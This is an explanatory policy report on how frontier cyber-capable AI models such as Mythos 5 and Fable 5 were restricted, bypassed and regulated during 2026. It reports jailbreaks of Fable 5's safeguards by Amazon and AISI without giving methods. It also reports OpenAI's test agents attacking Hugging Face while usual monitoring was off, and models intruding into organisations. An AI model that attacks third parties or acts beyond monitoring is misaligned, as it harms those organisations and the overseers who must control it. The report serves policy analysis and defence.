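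Anthropic largely concedes that too few defenders have access. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number. The counterargument is that a few members can protect many others, since a fix to a major operating system protects everybody who installs it. But such a fix doesn't correct a hospital's badly configured network or flaws in software that only one bank uses. Defenders also use these models for more than finding flaws. One Glasswing bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, and banks outside the programme did not have access to that model.

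Access to a capable model is less useful to defenders who lack the staff to act on its findings. A clinic without security staff, for example, gains little from a model that finds 50 problems, because nobody there can check and fix them. The signatories of the August letter seem to have recognised this, since they also asked for funding, training and hands-on help. They recommended cheaper models for broad coverage and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems, which would reduce the number of defenders who need the most dangerous models. That month Anthropic created a fund of $35 million in free use of its models to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

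In April, Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, urged Anthropic to release Mythos to the public, even in a version that refused too many cyber requests or passed risky ones to a weaker model. He thought that keeping a powerful model for internal use was itself risky, and that a company learns much more about a model once the public uses it. Two months later, Fable 5 used almost exactly the design he had suggested, so his disagreement with Anthropic was largely about timing.

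Later events partly support him. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so secrecy does not make a model harmless. Three days after Fable 5 launched, Amazon told the White House about a way round its safeguards. But public release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. Outsiders can also study a model without a general release, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. They may find fewer problems than millions of users would, but they can report what they find before criminals can use it.

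Some critics object that restricting access to models concentrates power, an objection that does not depend on how dangerous the models are. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan he was most struck by how much everyone relied on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that government control is also a risk, because officials could use their control over access to punish companies they dislike. It also warns that other countries may turn to Chinese models if the United States can cut them off from American ones.

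Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 is a small example of how a company can misuse this kind of control. The model's filters also covered distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, which rivals can use to copy a model. This filter protected the company's commercial position as well as any safety interest. At first, users who triggered it got answers from the weaker model without being told. Researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

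Defenders of restriction can reply that a public release is also a private company's decision, and that it puts people at risk who had no say in it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards (described in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). That would make the decision more accountable to voters, but it does not address the Stimson Center's worry that officials could abuse the power to block releases.

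Rivals will probably release similar models whatever any one company does. That is a good reason to prepare quickly, but it does not show that a company should release its own model today. If a comparable model is six months away, waiting gives defenders six months to prepare. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling if developers release early because they expect their rivals to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that responsible practices can also spread, because rivals copy Anthropic's when they see that these attract staff. The evidence from the spring is mixed, since OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber but sold GPT-5.5 to everyone.

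### Advocates of open models

The Stimson Center makes a broader case for models that anyone can download, arguing that they let people work together, check each other's results, run a model without sending their data to a company, and adapt it cheaply to the needs of poorer countries. It also argues that time and money spent on restricting access would do more good if spent on patching and other defences. It points out that the US administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027 while tightening control over AI models.

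Hugging Face's experience supports part of this case, since the company needed an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. An organisation that relies entirely on closed models may lose access to them while it is responding to an attack.

The comparison with open-source software is a weaker argument for release. The Stimson Center argues that a large community can spot bugs that one company would miss. But people can't read a model's parameters the way they read source code to find and correct a mistake, and a corrected version does not replace the copies others have already downloaded.

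Investing in defence does not require releasing a model early, since a government could pay for more patching and still ask developers to wait. The two policies compete only to the extent that they use the same money and attention. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and mainly objects to making it a lasting policy.

### Positions that cross the expected lines

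People's employers and general views on AI are poor guides to their positions on release.

| Who | What they might be expected to favour | What they argued |
|---|---|---|
| Boaz Barak, safety researcher | Holding Mythos back | Release it with strict safeguards |
| David Sacks, critic of Anthropic | Dismissing the warnings | Take the cyber threat seriously |
| White House officials, spring 2026 | Fast deployment | Don't extend Mythos to about 70 more organisations |
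| Dario Amodei, head of an AI company | Few limits on releases | Let governments block unsafe models |
| Alex Stamos, security executive | Doubting the threat if he distrusts the marketing | The threat is real and the marketing is absurd |
| Stimson Center, advocate of openness | Opposing every restriction | A temporary restriction may have been right |

People may want a restriction for several reasons at once, as the White House's position in the spring shows. Officials cited security when they opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to its model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tangermann cites. One source also said that more users would take up computing power and might hamper the government's own use of the model. Anthropic denied this. By June, it had added about 150 organisations.

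Restricting a release is also a much milder position than stopping development. Amodei calls halting AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). For people who think the greatest danger comes from what companies do with models internally, keeping a model from the public leaves most of the problem in place. Barak used that concern to argue for release, but others could use it to argue against training the model at all.

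### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics say Anthropic's warnings are advertising, because a model too dangerous to sell sounds like a very good model. Stamos compared the company's cheerful presentation of Mythos to announcing the atomic bomb in a children's cartoon. Another charge is regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit one's own company, for example by supporting requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. In October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Sacks accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

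Commercial motives could explain both Anthropic's November pause and Amodei's support for mandatory safety tests. Anthropic announced the pause less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news. Amodei writes that many recruits join because of the company's responsible practices, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly, so a reputation for caution is worth money to Anthropic. The safety tests he wants governments to require would also be easier for a large company to pay for than for a small one.

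Other facts fit the charge less well. Anthropic gave up sales of its best model for two months while OpenAI sold a close competitor to everyone. A government power to block unsafe models would also apply to Anthropic, whose models were the ones the US government restricted in June. Neither point rules out a commercial motive, because a company can accept a short-term loss for a better reputation. Amodei replied to Sacks in 2025 that people were making inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policy positions. Fortune (2025) reports that by then Sacks and the investor Reid Hoffman were trading accusations about Hoffman's political funding, which had no bearing on any model's capabilities.

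A warning from a company with a motive to exaggerate is weaker evidence, but it may still be true. Suppose Anthropic would issue a warning 90% of the time if a model were dangerous, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract attention. Someone who put the chance of danger at 50% should raise it to only 60% after hearing the warning. If Anthropic would issue a warning only 10% of the time when a model wasn't dangerous, the estimate should rise to 90%. In both cases, evidence from people with no commercial interest, such as AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, matters more. Suspicion is more useful for claims that outsiders can't check, such as those about flaws whose details Anthropic withheld, which was also Schneier's complaint.

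Advocates of release also have commercial interests. OpenAI sells cyber tools to defenders, Hugging Face hosts open models, and many of the security firms that signed the August letter profit when customers fear attacks. Dismissing arguments because of commercial interest would exclude nearly everyone in the dispute.

Sacks proposed a better way to judge Anthropic. In April he wrote that the company would have "a serious credibility problem" if "Mythos-related threats" did not materialise. Events can therefore count against the warning, but Sacks set no deadline and did not say what would qualify as a threat. If few threats appear, that could also mean the restriction worked, because Project Glasswing was meant to fix flaws before attackers could use them.

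In April, Wendy Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks, one of the Glasswing partners, said she expected "some sort of catastrophic attack" connected to AI agents before the end of the year. Her prediction has a deadline but a similar problem, because people could argue indefinitely about whether the Binance theft in October was catastrophic in her sense, or depended enough on AI to count.

The fairest way to run Sacks's test would be to look at organisations that fixed few vulnerabilities during the head start, because Project Glasswing can have done little to protect them. Attackers have been able to download models comparable to Mythos Preview since the autumn. If serious intrusions at these organisations stay at their usual level through 2027, Anthropic's warning that attacks could become much more frequent will look exaggerated. If intrusions rise sharply at these organisations and much less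 at those that patched quickly, both the warning and the effort to give defenders a head start will look justified.

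## How threat estimates have shaped government action

Developers normally decide who gets a new model, but a government can overrule them. The US government overruled Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted defenders.

### How the two models went offline

The US administration had just settled on a milder approach. Under an executive order of 2 June, federal agencies could screen selected models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Stimson Center. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* says that the screening was voluntary and that the White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing. Anthropic told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming and met no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon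 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Relations between the White House and Anthropic were already tense, however. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had recently threatened Anthropic with export controls for giving a foreign organisation access to Mythos. The White House linked the organisation to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had ended its access without needing a threat.

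Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government on 11 June. People familiar with Amazon told Fortune (2026) that Jassy mentioned the finding during a scheduled call about something else, while Axios reports that he called the Treasury secretary to express concern. At least five other companies also contacted officials. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic but also develops its own AI models, so it could both lose and gain from harm to Anthropic's business.

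Officials spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent an order that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone that evening.

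The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again and, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, also exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### What the bypass was worth to an attacker

Officials believed that Amazon had found a way to access the abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for the public. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering eight months earlier, now argued that the company was not cautious enough. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks doubted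 that a way to operate a cyberweapon could be anything but serious. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

Anthropic thought the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate a vulnerability, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk.

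Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and considered both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

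AISI's tests gave better support for the officials' concern. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads AISI's safeguards testing team. On launch day, Davies wrote that AISI had needed only a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions, and that after two more days its method sometimes worked for several steps of an attack. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, like the one AISI had found for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak was consistent with this, but it did not show that one was far away. It is unclear whether AISI's work influenced the order.

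The two sides were therefore estimating different things. Anthropic estimated what Amazon's method had given its researchers, while officials also worried about what somebody might get next. As an invented example, suppose attackers with full access to the model's abilities would cause $2 billion of losses before Anthropic could stop them. An official who sees a 10% chance that somebody will soon extend the bypass that far expects $200 million of losses, while somebody who puts the chance at 0.1% expects $2 million. The two could differ this much while agreeing about every result in Amazon's report.

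### An order that fitted the threat poorly

Barring foreigners was an odd response even if the officials' estimate was right. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a British hospital lost access. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted defenders could use, even though the safeguards Amazon had bypassed were on Fable 5. GPT-5.5 and other models that could produce the same results stayed available. An official told Axios that those models were not national security threats because they did not exceed Mythos's level. The official was judging the models' overall capabilities, whereas Anthropic was comparing what the bypass had produced.

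The restriction on foreigners makes more sense if officials feared that China would copy the model. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the bypass. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce letter relies on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. Yet Commerce barred foreigners of all nationalities from using the models, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve or what harm those users might do.

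Personal relations also affected the decision. One source said that the administration and Anthropic seemed not to understand each other, and officials complained that the company had treated their concern as trivial. This makes it hard to tell how much of the decision was based on an estimate of the threat.

Security executives led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked the government to reverse the order because they thought it would hurt defenders more than attackers. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that their letter had more than 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June, and AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) soon reported more than 100. Stamos argued that defenders were racing to fix flaws that China was already finding and stockpiling.

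The signatories argued that the order removed no real risk because other models could do the same security work, and also that it took the best models away from defenders. These claims are hard to reconcile for Fable 5, because if other models were just as useful for that work, defenders could switch to them with little loss. The claim about defenders is much stronger for Mythos 5. According to Stamos, only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a complete automated attack, so defenders who used them to test their own systems had no equal substitute.

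### What changed before the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new filter with the government's help. It says the filter blocks Amazon's bypass method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fixing this bypass does not show how many others remain.

The government also obtained promises. The German broadcaster DW describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell them promptly about serious bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The proposed scale has four criteria:

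- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work an attacker needs to make use of it
- how easily somebody can find or obtain it

Anthropic's description of Amazon's method implies low scores on the first two. The method might score higher on the last two, because the company told officials that it was relatively simple. The draft does not explain how to combine the scores, so two people could still disagree about a bypass that is easy to use but achieves little. The scores would at least show where they disagreed, which nobody had established before the government acted in June.

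The legal basis for the order remained doubtful. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A model's users never see its parameters or code, so it is uncertain whether answering their questions releases any technology. Commerce could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy, but its earlier rules did not count potential access alone as a release. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

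In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had followed no transparent legal process and had given it only verbal evidence. The company did not oppose government intervention in general, and two days before the order Amodei had called for compulsory outside testing, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, likewise argues that the United States lacks both a trusted way to assess such risks and proportionate remedies.

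Pausing only Fable 5's security features might have been a proportionate remedy, and would have left the rest of the model and all of Mythos 5 available. Anthropic could have offered this itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking said a pause or a quick fix would have prevented the order.

Losing the model was itself a security problem for America's allies. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and the European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares the episode to satellite navigation. Despite decades of alliance, Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because the United States might deny it the use of GPS. If allies respond to AI in the same way, more of them will use models that no American order can restrict.

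### The official warnings of 2026

On 22 June, while the two models were still offline, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the agencies expect advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and write that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

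The agencies cited no test, incident or figure in support. They may have had classified evidence, but a reader has to rely on their reputation. They asked company boards and executives, rather than only technical staff, to take five steps:

1. Disconnect systems that do not need to be reachable from outside, and limit access to the rest.
2. Install patches faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
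4. Check who can use important systems, and require strong proof of identity.
5. Practise responding to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

Two American agencies, the NSA and CISA, signed advice urging organisations to use AI for defence. At the time, another part of the US government was keeping Mythos 5 from vetted defenders.

Three months later, the prediction had only partly come true. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin also reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders cannot let AI act as freely. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a machine by mistake, but a hospital might have to close wards if an agent made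 a mistake while reconfiguring its network.

In November the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. The agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI could find. The two-year limit makes this warning easier to check than the Five Eyes statement, provided people can agree on how much AI an attack must involve.

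The NCSC's advice of 1 December cites public evidence. In the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh argues that progress in AI changes the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC based its warning on two OpenAI models having solved AISI's Zero Energy test, a result the agency called "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC told organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and install patches within hours.

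Zero Energy mainly showed what models can do after a break-in, whereas the advice to put fewer systems on the internet is meant to make break-ins harder. The advice is still reasonable, because each break-in is worth more to an attacker if the rest of the attack costs a few hundred dollars. But the test more directly supports watching for intruders inside the network.

Few organisations can follow the advice to patch within hours, given that the median time to patch in Verizon's study was 43 days. A hospital that can't stop its scanners for an update will find it easier to follow the other part of the advice and take the scanners' server off the internet.

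An accurate threat estimate matters less for this kind of advice than for an order to withdraw a model. An organisation that has removed old systems and practised its response is safer from ordinary criminals even if AI changes little. Withdrawing a model has no such benefit if the model was never the danger. But organisations can ignore advice, and those with no security staff may never read it.

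### The dispute over weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent a message or a software update. It relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly enough to break the protection. A weakness in a widely used method can be far more serious than a flaw in one program, because it affects every product that uses the method. Fixing it may require a new method, which organisations can take years to adopt. The new method does not protect encrypted data that attackers have already copied, which they can store and read later.

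AI has begun to find such weaknesses. Google DeepMind said in November that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two within weeks, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). Both were in 1024-bit RSA, an old and relatively weak version of a common method of encryption and digital signature.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced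 no pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agreed that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

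If five other groups each have an independent 20% chance of finding the same weakness within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% (1 − 0.8^5). A pause at two American companies would not change that figure. It could make the outcome worse if the companies would otherwise have found the weakness first and helped others replace the affected method.

The case for a pause is that research can create a danger as well as reveal one. If the companies are far ahead of everyone else, the five groups might each have a 2% chance, and the total would fall to about 10%. A new discovery at one of the companies would then add a real risk of theft or leaks, while a pause would give organisations time to replace methods that researchers already know to be weak. The case therefore depends mainly on how far ahead the companies are, which outsiders have too little information to estimate. The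 short lag between closed and open-weight models suggests that a large lead would not last long.

The NSA protects American government systems but also collects foreign intelligence, so it could exploit a secret weakness as well as help to fix it. A small team working with the agency would reduce the risk of leaks but give the NSA more influence over who learns about a weakness and when.

In an earlier attempt to control cryptography, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s to keep it from adversaries. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and that the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. The comparison is imperfect because those controls covered data-protection tools that researchers had already published. The present dispute concerns unpublished ways of attacking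 encryption, which are easier to keep secret until somebody else finds them.

### The White House Accord and the bills before Congress

In September the administration returned to voluntary measures. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

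The Accord is better suited to preventing accidents like those of 2026 than to preventing crime. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own tests, where competent auditors might have noticed that the usual monitoring was off. But a company can pass an audit and still sell a model whose safeguards criminals can bypass. The Accord also does not cover the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models, and a signatory that breaks a voluntary promise faces no legal penalty.

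Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
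- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

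Approval before release might have replaced June's hurried telephone calls with an orderly decision, but it might not have caught the problem. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI and others together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, yet Amazon found a new bypass within days. A regulator would therefore also need rules for responding when someone finds a weakness in a model that millions of people already use. All three proposals would let the government block a model, but that power is most useful if officials must first establish how much the weakness adds to what attackers can already do.

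Anthropic circulated a narrower proposal of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evidence like Amazon's would be unlikely to meet that standard. The standard would prevent a repeat of what happened in June, but it might also prevent the government from acting while a danger was still uncertain. Safety advocates considered the draft too weak. Anthropic said it would rewrite another part, which would have overridden some state laws.

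Liability, unlike approval, does not require officials to predict which model is dangerous. If OpenAI had to pay for whatever its agents did to Hugging Face, it would have a financial reason to isolate its tests properly. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as adding such liability, but it covers unintended actions, so it would do much less about a criminal who deliberately uses a model to attack somebody. Liability also works poorly when the victim never learns of the intrusion, as happened with two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered.

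### China and the European Union

China's draft export controls are almost the opposite of the US order of June. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not their use through a website, app or programming interface, which the US order restricted. China would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases.

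China says one aim of its draft export rules is to prevent misuse, but they would not stop criminals who have already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro or who rent access to a Chinese model online. The rules could matter more for future models if developers needed permission before publishing them. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests the government does not intend to stop them. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China's economic planning agency also promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

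The European Union's AI Act (2024) legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which explains how developers can comply, lists cyber attack among the risks they should assess. The Act's requirements also apply to foreign developers that offer such models in the EU, including those that publish their models' parameters.

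The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) regulates the software and devices that attackers target. Since September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. From December 2027, they must also provide security updates for new products for a set period, normally at least five years. This addresses one cause of late fixes, which is that makers stop supporting their equipment. The Act does not require hospitals to install the updates, and the update requirement will not generally cover scanners they bought years before it took effect.

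| Measure | Part of the threat model it acts on | Threat it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 12 June | Access, by nationality | Attackers who use other models |
| Executive order of 2 June | Capability, through voluntary tests before release | Bypasses that people find after release |
| Five Eyes and NCSC advice | Defence | Attacks on organisations that cannot follow it |
| NSA's reported request | Capability, by slowing the search for weaknesses | Discoveries by other groups |
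| White House Accord | Access, through controls inside six companies | Misuse of other companies' models |
| FRONTIER Act | Access, through the power to block models | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| MONITOR Act | Access, through approval before release | Accidents while a company tests its own models |
| SAFE AI Act | Capability and liability | Deliberate attacks with foreign open-weight models |
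| China's draft export controls | Access to technology from abroad | Misuse of online services and public models |
| EU AI Act | Capability and access | Attackers who already have a copy |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Defence | Old equipment and patches that nobody installs |

Most of these measures concern access to AI models, so they lose much of their effect once a comparable open-weight model appears. None acts directly on attackers, for instance by making police more likely to catch them. That gap matters most for open-weight models, where no developer can close an attacker's account.

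Any new American law will probably take longer than that. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in March 2027, they would not begin until September 2028. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in those 18 months.
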